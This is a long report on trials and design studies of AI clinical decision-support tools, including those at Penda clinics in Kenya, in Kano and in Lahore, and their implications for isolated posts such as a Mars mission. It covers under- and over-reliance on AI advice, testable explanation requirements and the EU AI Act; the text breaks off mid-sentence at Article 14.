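It may seem odd that the group with more failures had the better adjusted result. Without any adjustment, the odds ratio would be 1.08, slightly against the tool. But the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a comparison:

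| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 95 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic removes the distortion by comparing patients within each clinic.

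In the trial, the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the true effect was between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the reduction in the adjusted odds of failure. The actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

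The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Space crews and polar stations will never treat enough patients to settle such questions, so people designing tools for those settings will have to judge them mainly by users' decisions and errors.

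The tool looked better on those measures. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost. But Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Penda already audited its clinicians closely, so it had less room for improvement than a clinic without such checks.

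### A thousand red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice, recorded whether the clinician had followed it, and judged whether the clinician's response was justified:

| | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Advice unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
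| **Clinician followed the advice fully** | **195** |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| **Panel considered the response justified** | **284** |
| Panel considered the response not justified | 716 |

About 92% of the advice was at least mostly appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of it, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Of the 716 unjustified responses, at most 82 were to advice that was neutral or worse, and in at most 195 the clinician fully followed the advice. Therefore, in at least 439 alerts (44%), the advice was at least mostly appropriate, the clinician did not fully follow it, and the panel considered that decision unjustified.

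This looks like under-reliance on a large scale, but some of the advice may have been impossible to carry out. During the 2025 rollout, Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians typed up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the alert came too late. Clinicians' feedback also led Penda to stop the tool from requesting tests that its clinics did not have. Penda had worked on both problems before the trial began, but probably had not fully solved them. Advice can also be safe and appropriate but unnecessary, such as a suggestion to repeat a normal measurement.

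The rollout also suggests that clinicians could have followed more of the advice. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. For those who couldn't, the software ran silently and recorded what it would have displayed. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool, told each one how they compared with their colleagues and praised those who used it well. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in that group and stayed at 40% in the other. If coaching was enough to get clinicians to act on an alert, the advice was presumably feasible.

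Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, so coaching was not the only change. A clinician can also sometimes clear a red alert by rewording the note without changing the treatment. Each explanation is therefore probably true for some alerts, but the available figures don't show how many. Designers could find out by asking clinicians who leave a red alert unresolved to choose a reason, such as "test not available", "patient declined" or "I disagree".

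The tool's design should depend on why clinicians do not follow its advice. If they could follow it but reject it, training or a clearer reason for the alert may help. If they cannot follow it, the tool needs data on which tests and drugs the clinic has. The second problem would be more common in an isolated clinic, and a ship's crew would face it whenever the tool recommended a brain scan.

### Health workers in Kano

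Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a similar second opinion in two private clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria. Their working paper, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, has not been peer reviewed. The users were 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and normally work under a nurse or physician, but may be the main provider of care in rural public clinics.

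The study covered 660 patient visits between January and May 2025. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. Next, a physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the AI's advice could not harm anyone. The physician later compared the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

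The workers liked the tool. They reported that it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they reported an error by the model in only 0.5%. They may have left some errors unreported because each report required a written explanation. At the end of the study, more than half agreed that the model sometimes made mistakes. They also acted on its comments, changing prescriptions in 54% of visits, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%.

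On average, the model recommended 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The workers followed 34% of all the recommendations. Dividing the average number they followed by the average number they received shows how well they selected the helpful ones:

| Type of recommendation | Followed, if it moved the plan towards the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan away |
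|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The workers were only slightly more likely to follow a helpful recommendation than an unhelpful one. They were more selective about prescriptions and advice for patients, perhaps because they could compare these with their own experience. For laboratory tests, their choices were barely better than chance. The percentages are approximate, because the physician's plan is not always right and the researchers used another language model, GPT-5, to classify the recommendations. Still, they give little support to the idea that a person who makes the final decision will filter out an AI's poor advice.

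### Why reviewers disagreed about the same patients

The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, which was not statistically significant. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% by 2.5 percentage points. But the revised plans also contained about a quarter more tests that the physicians considered useless.

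Academic physicians from Kano, who had not met the patients, saw a larger improvement in the revised plans than the treating physicians did. Two of them reviewed each of 59 cases, with access to the worker's two plans, the treating physician's notes and the test results. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 15.8 percentage points lower for the revised plans. For the same 59 patients, the treating physicians' ratings improved by only 3.6 points, which could easily be chance. Abaluck and colleagues had mostly selected patients whose original plan seemed especially harmful or whose rating had changed a lot, so the sizes of these effects do not apply to patients in general. The disagreement between the two groups of reviewers is still informative.

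Much of the disagreement between the academic and treating physicians seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians gave more credit for this than the treating physicians. The academics may have better understood the long-term risk. Or the treating physicians, having spoken to the patients, may have doubted that they would keep taking the tablets, or thought that they had come to the clinic for something else. Only a longer study of patient outcomes could show who was right.

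The disagreement also affects how much weight to give Penda's results, because both Penda studies measured quality of care partly by having physicians read notes. A physician reading notes can see whether a plan is complete and consistent, but can't tell if the clinician overlooked a rash.

For a more objective measure, the researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms extra laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. The AI's comments led workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. The comments also led workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, but only one of each was positive. Workers did not detect significantly more cases.

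The model's advice was correct in the case where the worker dropped a malaria test that would have been positive. The advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Correct advice can therefore still lead to a wrong action if the user misreads it, and a user working alone has no colleague to notice the mistake.

The health worker's incomplete notes explain part of the model's poor advice. When Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the physician's account of the symptoms and examination instead, its recommendations on tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Better questioning by the health worker would help, but would not by itself make the tool's advice reliable.

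### Physicians with wrong advice in Lahore

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, held between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Taking part in person or by video call, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

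| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those cases and were about 37 percentage points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. With a tool that is wrong in one case out of ten, the same effect would lower the average reasoning score by about 2.8 points. Nearly all the harm would fall on the few patients about whom the tool was wrong, so the average understates the danger to them.

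Both groups had AI, so the trial measures the effect of the AI's errors, not the effect of access to it. Physicians without AI might have done worse than either group. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared physicians with and without access to a language model. Those with access scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The two trials had different participants, so their scores can't be compared directly. Together, though, the trials suggest that AI can help physicians considerably on average and still mislead them when it is wrong.

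In the earlier trial, the language model working alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they evidently did not use some of its good answers. AI-trained physicians in the same country may therefore have rejected right advice in one trial and followed wrong advice in the other.

### Does training users help?

Neither of these trials tested the effect of training, because every participant had received it. In the Lahore trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent harm from wrong advice, but the harm might have been greater without it. Because the earlier trial also had no untrained group, the benefit of access is not evidence that physicians need AI education, although the researchers concluded that they do. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of the participants and then give everyone a mixture of right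 and wrong advice.

Penda's coaching provides some indirect evidence. In the first month, before the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the following weeks, they made 12.7% fewer. The technical improvements came at about the same time, so coaching may explain only part of the larger reduction.

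The coaching also taught clinicians to act on alerts rather than to recognise bad ones. At Penda, where most red alerts were appropriate, following more of them was a reasonable goal. In Kano, where more than a third of the recommendations moved plans away from the physician's, the same coaching could have led workers to follow more bad advice as well as more good advice. A clinic therefore needs to know how accurate its tool is before deciding what to train people to do.

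Users may also learn from the tool. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the rollout, while it stayed at 45–50% among clinicians without it. The clinicians with AI Consult had apparently started to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. That would be valuable at a polar station, where the software might fail. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance could also erode clinicians' skills, and a rollout of less than three months is too short to rule that out.

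*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a teaching exercise for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on the limits of AI with practice on an AI chatbot. Similar practice could also help crew medical officers, particularly if it includes cases where the AI is wrong and they learn of the error afterwards.

### Who erred in which direction

| | Penda, Kenya | Kano, Nigeria | Lahore, Pakistan (2025) |
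|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Clinical officers | Community health extension workers | Physicians with AI training |
| Cases | Their own patients | Real patients whom a physician then treated | Written cases |
| Quality of the advice | 92% of reviewed red alerts at least mostly appropriate | 53% of recommendations moved the plan towards the physician's | Deliberate errors in half the cases for one group |
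| Main error | Not following good advice | Ignoring much good advice and following some bad advice | Following bad advice |

Researchers in Kenya and Pakistan could each observe mainly one kind of error, so their results don't show that Kenyan clinical officers are sceptical and Pakistani physicians gullible. Only 42 of Penda's 1,000 red alerts contained advice that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate, so the clinicians had few opportunities to follow bad advice. In Lahore, the difference between the groups came from inserted errors, so the trial could detect over-reliance but not how often physicians rejected good advice. Only the Kano study counted responses to many helpful and many unhelpful recommendations from the same tool.

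The timing of the model's advice may also have contributed. At Penda and in Kano, clinicians had usually written down a plan before they saw the model's feedback on it, and people tend to hold on to their first assessment. The physicians in Lahore could read ChatGPT's diagnosis before settling on their own. None of the studies varied this timing, so this is a guess, but designers could easily test it.

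### From city clinics to an isolated post

None of these studies took place in an isolated post. The physicians in the Lahore study saw no patients. Penda's urban clinics have a laboratory and a pharmacy on site. The Kano clinics are in a large city, and even at the smaller one a physician was always available by video or phone. The Kano health workers reported that outside the study they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. A worker who cannot refer such patients would have to act on many of the plans in which the physicians found errors.

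AI Consult also depends on an internet connection, because the patient record and the model are both on remote servers. In Nairobi, a delay of a few seconds made some of the advice useless. On a ship with a slow satellite link, many alerts might arrive after the medic had given the drug.

The models have also changed. Both Penda studies and the 2025 Lahore trial used GPT-4o, while a later Lahore trial, the one with the traffic light, used ChatGPT-5.1. Newer models probably give better advice, which would reduce the harm from following it and increase the harm from ignoring it. A better model won't necessarily make health workers better at spotting its remaining mistakes, and it won't supply a missing test.

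Some newer research covers health workers more like those in remote villages. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, 2026) collected more than 5,000 questions from community health workers in Rwanda and compared answers from several AI systems with those from local clinicians. The AI answers were generally better and far cheaper, although their quality dropped slightly in the local language. These results are encouraging about the quality of the advice, but the study was not a trial of how health workers use it.

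## How are requirements for explanation and trust written?

A requirement states what a product must do in terms that a tester can check. For example, a tester can use a stopwatch to check "The system shall respond within three seconds." "The system shall be explainable" fails as a requirement because it doesn't specify who must understand what, or what would count as failure. A developer could print every number in the model and claim to have met it. A medical officer who learned nothing from the printout could disagree, and a tester would have no way to settle the dispute.

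The requirement "The crew shall trust the system" is also flawed because a team could meet it by making the tool more persuasive, which does harm whenever the tool is wrong. A useful trust requirement therefore has to be about reliance.

### Who must understand what?

Software engineers use the term non-functional requirement for a quality such as speed, security or ease of use, rather than a task the software performs. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) treats explainability as such a quality. In this approach, an explanation requirement specifies the user, the situation and what the user needs to understand.

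*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) argues that no single explanation covers a whole system for everyone, because people want to understand different aspects of it for different purposes. An engineer may want to find a fault, while a user may want to know whether to rely on the output. The same text can therefore be an explanation for a cardiologist but not for a medic with 40 hours of training.

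On the Mars ship, one vague sentence about explainability would become at least three requirements. In the first minutes of an emergency, the medical officer needs to know why the tool recommends a drug and what would make the drug unsafe. An hour later, a flight surgeon on Earth needs to know which readings the tool received. After the mission, an engineer needs to know why the model ranked a clot above a bleed.

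Testers can measure officers' understanding, for instance by asking what finding would change the tool's advice. But an officer may understand why the tool recommends a drug and still give it to the wrong patient, so a requirement also needs a criterion for the officer's decision.

### Source, depth and scope

Once a team knows who needs an explanation, it has to specify what kind of information the explanation must contain. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, describe three dimensions for this purpose. The pneumonia app from the earlier examples can illustrate each of them:

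| Dimension | Less demanding kind | More demanding kind |
|---|---|---|
| Source: where the explanation comes from | Post-hoc rationalisation: another program compares the app's inputs and outputs and infers that the breathing rate mattered | Introspective: the app displays the rule it actually applied to this child |
| Depth: how far back the explanation goes | Attribute: "The breathing rate counted most" | Model: "The app learned this from past cases, and few of them were newborns" |
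| Scope: how many cases the explanation covers | Justification: why this child received this diagnosis | Teaching: how slow the breathing would have to be for the app to recommend home care |

Sheh and Monteath divide attribute explanations into those that only identify the important inputs and those that describe how the model used them. A heatmap on an X-ray is the first kind, because it marks a region of the lung without describing how the model used it.

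The depth of an explanation matters when a user wants to know where else a tool will fail. In one of Sheh and Monteath's examples, a military machine mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its operators would want to know which parts of the image led to the mistake, but also what in the machine's training caused it, because that may suggest where the machine will make the same mistake again. A ship's medical officer would similarly want to know whether the tool's training data included anyone who had lived in weightlessness. Sheh and Monteath found that researchers had largely neglected both model and teaching explanations.

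Users may be unable to tell an introspective explanation from a post-hoc one. Interviews and user tests can't establish an explanation's source, so engineers with access to the software have to verify it. Requiring an introspective explanation also restricts the choice of model. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, can provide every combination in the table. Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc to some degree, so a strict requirement could exclude the most accurate model available.

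The kind of explanation to require depends on its purpose. If a service robot takes an unexpected route, Sheh and Monteath think a plausible explanation the user accepts may be better than a true one. That may be harmless in a robot, but a plausible reason for a wrong drug could persuade the officer to give it. For accident investigations and legal compliance, Sheh and Monteath would require the true reason and an account of how the model came to work that way.

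### Asking about scenarios and watching people work

Elicitation means finding out what users and other affected people need from a system. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) recommends starting by listing everyone whose trust depends on the explanations, including regulators as well as operators. The team then recruits representatives of each group and describes the situations in which they would use the system.

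*Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (Taylor, Jay and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to the nuclear sector. The researchers presented scenarios to 16 stakeholders, asked what each would want to know, and compared the answers with the ways people normally explain things. Scenarios help because it is easier to say what one would ask a robot that has just turned back than to define a good explanation in general. Other researchers have used short stories about ethical problems instead of direct questions, because people asked directly tend to give answers that make them look good.

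Luckcuck and colleagues illustrate two kinds of question with a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. An operator might ask why the rover went to one point instead of another. The rover could report that its sensors had detected an obstacle and show a picture for the operator to check. An inspector might ask why the rover cannot go to a particular point. The software would try out the instruction without moving the rover and show which safety rule blocked it. A medical officer could use the same function in training, for example to check whether the tool would still recommend the drug for a patient with a head injury.

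Luckcuck and colleagues also suggest giving less detail in an emergency, when reading would delay action. They proposed this as a design but did not test how operators perform with it. A nuclear store is hazardous, but not remote if the operators can stop the rover and call an engineer.

Observation can uncover needs that people don't think to mention. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care during their normal shifts. Four researchers grouped the notes by similarity, then matched the groups to five dimensions of explanation drawn from earlier literature. The team also interviewed six AI experts and sorted the answers under the same dimensions. They derived one broad requirement from each dimension and divided it into two design principles. They mainly conclude that practitioners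 need to know why a recommendation makes sense for the patient, more than how the algorithm produced it.

The study started from five dimensions, so it was likely to end with five requirements, but the researchers kept a separate group for notes that fitted none of the dimensions. These notes concerned matters such as staffing and shifts, which the researchers treated as working conditions rather than another dimension of explanation. In a remote clinic, such conditions could determine whether anyone has time to read an explanation. Home-care staff often work alone with a patient, but they can usually phone someone for help.

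### Acting out a mission to Mars

Wojdecka and Platt could not observe a medical officer on the way to Mars, so for *Transdisciplinary Design of Trust-Driven Clinical Decision Support Interface for Cyber-Physical Human Teams* they asked experts to imagine one. Wojdecka interviewed 25 people with expertise in fields such as space medicine, astronaut training, engineering and human factors. She and Platt then used the interviews to map the factors that affect trust in three directions.

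The astronaut's trust in the software is trust in the usual sense. The software's "trust" in the astronaut is an estimate of how well the astronaut can perform a task at that moment, which would fall if the astronaut were short of oxygen. The software's "trust" in itself is an estimate of how sound its data and model are, which would fall if two sensors disagreed.

Groups of 4 to 15 experts then took part in workshops. They chose a two-year mission with four astronauts and invented a character for each astronaut and for the software. Two of the astronauts had medical backgrounds, one as a doctor and one as a psychologist. In small teams, the experts acted out six medical scenarios at different stages of the mission. They mapped on a worksheet how the astronaut's trust and the software's estimate of the astronaut rose and fell. The researchers derived requirements for the interface from the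 scenarios and maps.

Wojdecka, Balint and Platt (2025) describe two of the scenarios in *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight*. In one, an astronaut worried about medical privacy hides the effects of severe sleep loss. The software detects unusual sleep, but its data sources disagree, and the astronaut refuses to discuss it and becomes confused. The researchers concluded from this that the software needs separate private and crew-wide health screens, and that the crew should agree before launch on rules for when it alerts the medical officer.

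In the other scenario, an astronaut walking on Mars feels a sharp pain in the hip. The software gives simple guidance by voice and on a display in the astronaut's line of sight, and later helps the medical officer with an ultrasound examination in the habitat. The researchers concluded that the interface should show less detail during the walk and should show the officer the likelihood and consequences of each possible diagnosis as a picture.

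The resulting design, ExMEDI, displays risk and uncertainty as coloured areas. One colour marks the uncertainty that onboard tests could remove, which would help the officer decide whether an independent check is worth the time and supplies. For the crewmate who can no longer speak, the display could show that no test on the ship can distinguish a clot from a bleed. ExMEDI also shows how far the diagnosis or treatment has progressed, so another crew member can take over partway through.

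When the software judges that an astronaut is distressed or short of time, it offers fewer options or gives direct instructions. A confused astronaut may be unable to use anything more complicated. But the simpler screen may leave out evidence against the advice when the astronaut is least able to question it. Astronauts can switch back to the detailed version, though one who is badly impaired may not think to do so.

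Role-play worked well for finding problems with privacy and handovers, but it could not show whether an explanation would expose a wrong diagnosis. The researchers deliberately set clinical accuracy aside, and some scenarios used "Condition A" and "Condition B" instead of real diagnoses. An expert played the software, so it could make only the mistakes that a person thought to act out. The experts knew spaceflight well, but they met in workshops and video calls on Earth and had no patient to treat. Wojdecka and Platt leave the effects on medical decisions under pressure to future research.

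### Five requirements from Bangladesh

Islam, Islam and colleagues, in *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, studied what people in Bangladesh want from health apps. In this 2026 study, 137 people used one of three symptom checkers (Ada, Symptomate or WebMD) for a real health concern of their own and then completed a survey. The researchers also consulted ten clinicians, six experts in explainable AI and four app developers. They combined the answers into five core requirements:

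- collaboration between people and AI, with clinical validation
- transparent logic paths
- personalisation to the user's context
- cultural and linguistic relevance
- trust calibration and ethical safeguards

These headings are useful, but none is testable yet. For example, "Cultural and linguistic relevance" could become "A health worker who reads only Bangla can correctly state what the app recommends and what finding would change the recommendation." A tester could check this by recruiting such health workers and asking them.

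The groups also wanted different things. Clinicians put their own judgement ahead of the app's output and wanted a physician to mediate between the app and the patient. Users also wanted a person to confirm the app's advice. A hospital team could specify that, but in a remote setting there may be no physician. The team would then have to replace clinical validation with something available on site, such as a measurement or a second crew member.

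The participants also differed greatly from typical remote users. The apps worked only in English, so the researchers recruited English readers. About 68% were aged 18 to 24, 88% were studying for or had completed a first degree, and only five of the 137 used health apps regularly. Graduates reported less trust than current undergraduates (3.14 against 3.66 on a five-point scale). Islam and colleagues suggest that completing a degree makes people more critical, but the survey did not test this. They expect the problems they found to be worse among people who do not read English.

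### What health workers in rural India said

The interviews with community health workers in Uttar Pradesh come closer to a remote setting. When Okolo and colleagues asked the 21 workers in the 2021 study what they understood by artificial intelligence, all of them said they knew nothing about it. After watching the video about the pneumonia app, nine suggested that it must be looking for visible symptoms, and ten compared it with how they diagnose patients themselves. Some assumed that if the app could recognise pneumonia, it could also recognise other illnesses, including cancer. Most of the workers said they would trust the app, even though they had been told in the video that it sometimes makes mistakes.

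Designers can infer requirements from these answers that no worker asked for. For example, a designer who hears the suggestion that the app might detect cancer should list the conditions it cannot diagnose. Three workers said they would not tell patients if the app malfunctioned or disagreed with the worker, because they feared losing the patients' trust. The app might therefore need to give workers a simple way to explain a disagreement to a family.

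Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, then studied explanations directly. They interviewed 35 community health workers in western Uttar Pradesh and gave them a mock app for detecting jaundice in newborns. Each worker photographed a baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. The app then showed a preset diagnosis and two visual explanations, which were simplified versions of LIME and SHAP. These are common methods for estimating how much each input influenced a model's output. The workers thought aloud as they looked at the displays.

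Many of the workers thought the explanations described the symptoms of jaundice, when they were meant to show what the model had relied on. The colours added to the confusion because the workers already had firm ideas about what each colour meant. They also treated the diagnosis as a definite decision rather than a prediction that might be wrong, and some doubted their own expertise when they saw it.

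Even so, the workers strongly favoured explanations in the app. They expected them to teach new skills and to increase patients' trust in both the app and the workers. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), which concerns AI role-play training for health workers in rural India, cites this research as an example of a recurring problem in which health workers have to use tools whose failures they are not prepared to recognise.

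The participants were more like remote users than those in most studies of explanation, although the interviews took place in community health centres with researchers in the room. The interviews involved no sick baby and no case in which the app missed jaundice. The study therefore shows how workers interpreted the displays, but not whether the displays would help them catch a mistake.

### Do users know what would help them?

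The jaundice study raises an objection to elicitation in general, because the workers wanted explanations they could not interpret correctly. Similarly, health workers in Kano liked the tool but were poor at telling its helpful recommendations from its unhelpful ones. People may also prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study of 38 people that found a preference for explanations that referred to causes. Its researchers suggested that these explanations may have been popular because they were longer and more detailed.

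If users ask for a particular display, such as one showing the most influential inputs, a team should treat the request as an idea to test rather than a requirement. But the team should still ask users, because they know things about their work that designers do not. Penda's clinicians knew which tests their clinics lacked, and the nurses in Thailand knew that many clinics had no room they could darken for eye photographs. A team can write facts like these into a specification once it has confirmed them.

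If most users misread a display in testing, the team can reject or redesign it without waiting for a trial. A display that users read correctly still needs further testing, because people can understand it and still follow bad advice.

Users may also have good reasons for wanting explanations that don't help with the next decision. The health workers wanted to learn, and a tool that teaches them would be valuable even if its explanations did not help them catch errors. Because a long explanation may work well for study but be useless during an emergency, a team should write and test a separate requirement for learning, for instance by measuring what workers can diagnose without the app after six months.

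### A worked requirement for a crew medical officer

Suppose the draft specification for the Mars ship contains the sentence "The system shall explain its recommendations so that the crew can trust them." To make this requirement testable, the team starts with one decision, whether to give the anti-clotting drug to the crewmate who cannot speak.

The officer cannot rule out a bleed, but low blood sugar can also make a person unable to speak, and the officer can test for it with a finger-prick meter. The officer may also remember a head injury that is missing from the medical record. Either finding would be a reason not to give the drug. The team could replace the vague sentence with the following requirement, in which every figure is illustrative:

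| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| User | A crew medical officer with about 40 hours of medical training |
| Situation | Sudden loss of speech, when a reply from Earth would take at least eight minutes |
| Subject of the explanation | Why the tool recommends the drug, and which findings would make the drug unsafe |
| Display, in this order | (1) Care that is safe for both a clot and a bleed; (2) the facts the model received, with a question about anything missing, such as a head injury; (3) the check; (4) the recommendation, its calibrated confidence and the main alternative; (5) on request, the relevant guideline |
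| Time | Items 1–3 appear within 3 seconds. Item 4 appears within 3 seconds after the officer enters the result of the check or skips it |
| Offline operation | All five items work with the radio link switched off. The tool sends the case to Earth as soon as a link is available |
| Independent check | The officer measures blood sugar with a separate meter and reads the number directly |
| Acceptance criterion | In simulated emergencies with the link off, officers reject at least 80% of seeded errors and follow at least 90% of right recommendations |

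A seeded error is wrong advice that testers include on purpose. In this test, the tool might recommend the drug for a patient with low blood sugar or one whose head injury is missing from the record.

The specification should also define the source, depth and scope of the explanation. For source, engineers can compare the facts on the screen with the log of what the model received. If the tool also displays a claim that one fact mattered most, they need to find out whether that claim comes from introspection or is a guess made afterwards. Stating whether the training data included people who had lived in weightlessness would add depth, and listing the findings that would make the drug unsafe would add scope.

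The officer measures the blood sugar before seeing the tool's recommendation. This order may reduce automation bias, though the team should test the opposite order too. The officer can skip the check because a delay may destroy brain tissue.

Both halves of the acceptance criterion are necessary. An officer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error, and one who accepts everything would follow all the right advice. To choose the thresholds, the team can estimate the expected harm for different combinations. Let c be the share of wrong advice that the officer rejects and a the share of right advice that the officer follows. As in the earlier example, the tool is right in 90% of cases, following wrong advice does 400 units of harm, and the officer's own plan does 30 on average. The expected harm per case is then:

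0.1(1 − c) × 400 + [0.9(1 − a) + 0.1c] × 30

| Wrong advice rejected (c) | Right advice followed (a) | Expected harm per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 40.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 30.0 |
| 40% | 90% | 27.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 13.1 |

If officers follow 90% of the right advice, using the tool is better than working alone only when they reject more than about 34% of the wrong advice. To halve the harm that occurs when they work alone, they would need to reject about 75% of it, so a threshold of 80% leaves a small margin.

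These figures assume that officers catch the tool's real mistakes as often as the seeded ones. But the seeded errors don't include mistakes that officers can't detect on the ship, such as missing a bleed with no outward sign. If half of the tool's real mistakes were undetectable, an officer who caught 80% of the others would catch only 40% overall. The expected harm would then be 27.9, only slightly below the 30 from working alone, and the time spent on the check could cancel the difference. Before setting the threshold, the team should review past cases with known diagnoses to estimate what share of the tool's mistakes an officer could detect with the ship's equipment. If the share is low, the tool should withhold the drug recommendation and show only the care that is safe for both conditions.

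The other figures also need evidence. The team can measure officers' unaided accuracy by testing them without the tool, and physicians and the crew can judge how serious each kind of mistake would be. The three-second limit matches the average response time Penda's engineers achieved, but a ship's team should base its limit on how soon the patient needs the drug, minus the time it takes to measure blood sugar and prepare a dose.

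If the officer were the patient, a less trained crewmate would take over and the thresholds would change. The crewmate's unaided plan does 60 units of harm on average, so rejecting right advice would do twice as much harm as it does when the officer rejects it. The team would need a separate acceptance criterion for the crewmate that gives more weight to following right advice.

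## What do laws, standards and agencies require?

The requirement for the Mars ship ends with a test in which officers must reject most of the wrong advice and follow most of the right advice. Laws and standards on explanation rarely require such a test. Most require developers to give users information or a way to override the tool, but not to show that users then make better decisions. European and US regulators have no authority over a clinic in rural India, but developers design products to satisfy those regulators, and clinics elsewhere may buy the same products.

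### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law across the European Union. It entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages, and those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A medical AI tool normally counts as high-risk if EU law requires an independent body to assess it before sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

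Developers can also keep selling a model already on the market before the relevant date, unless they significantly change its design. A shipping company could therefore buy a medical tool in 2029 that does not meet the new duties. But a tool intended for public authorities, such as a state-run polar station, must comply by 2 August 2030.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under their own authority. The system's instructions must state its purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, and the hardware and maintenance it needs. Where relevant, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups of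 people and what information it can provide to explain its output.

Such instructions could help a health worker who is working without help. If they gave the accuracy for newborns separately, she would know when to be more careful. They could also state that positive results are less reliable where a disease is rare, as in the earlier hospital and village example. But the developer owes this information to the deployer, which in a health programme may be an office in the capital, and the health worker may never see the instructions.

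Article 14 covers human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

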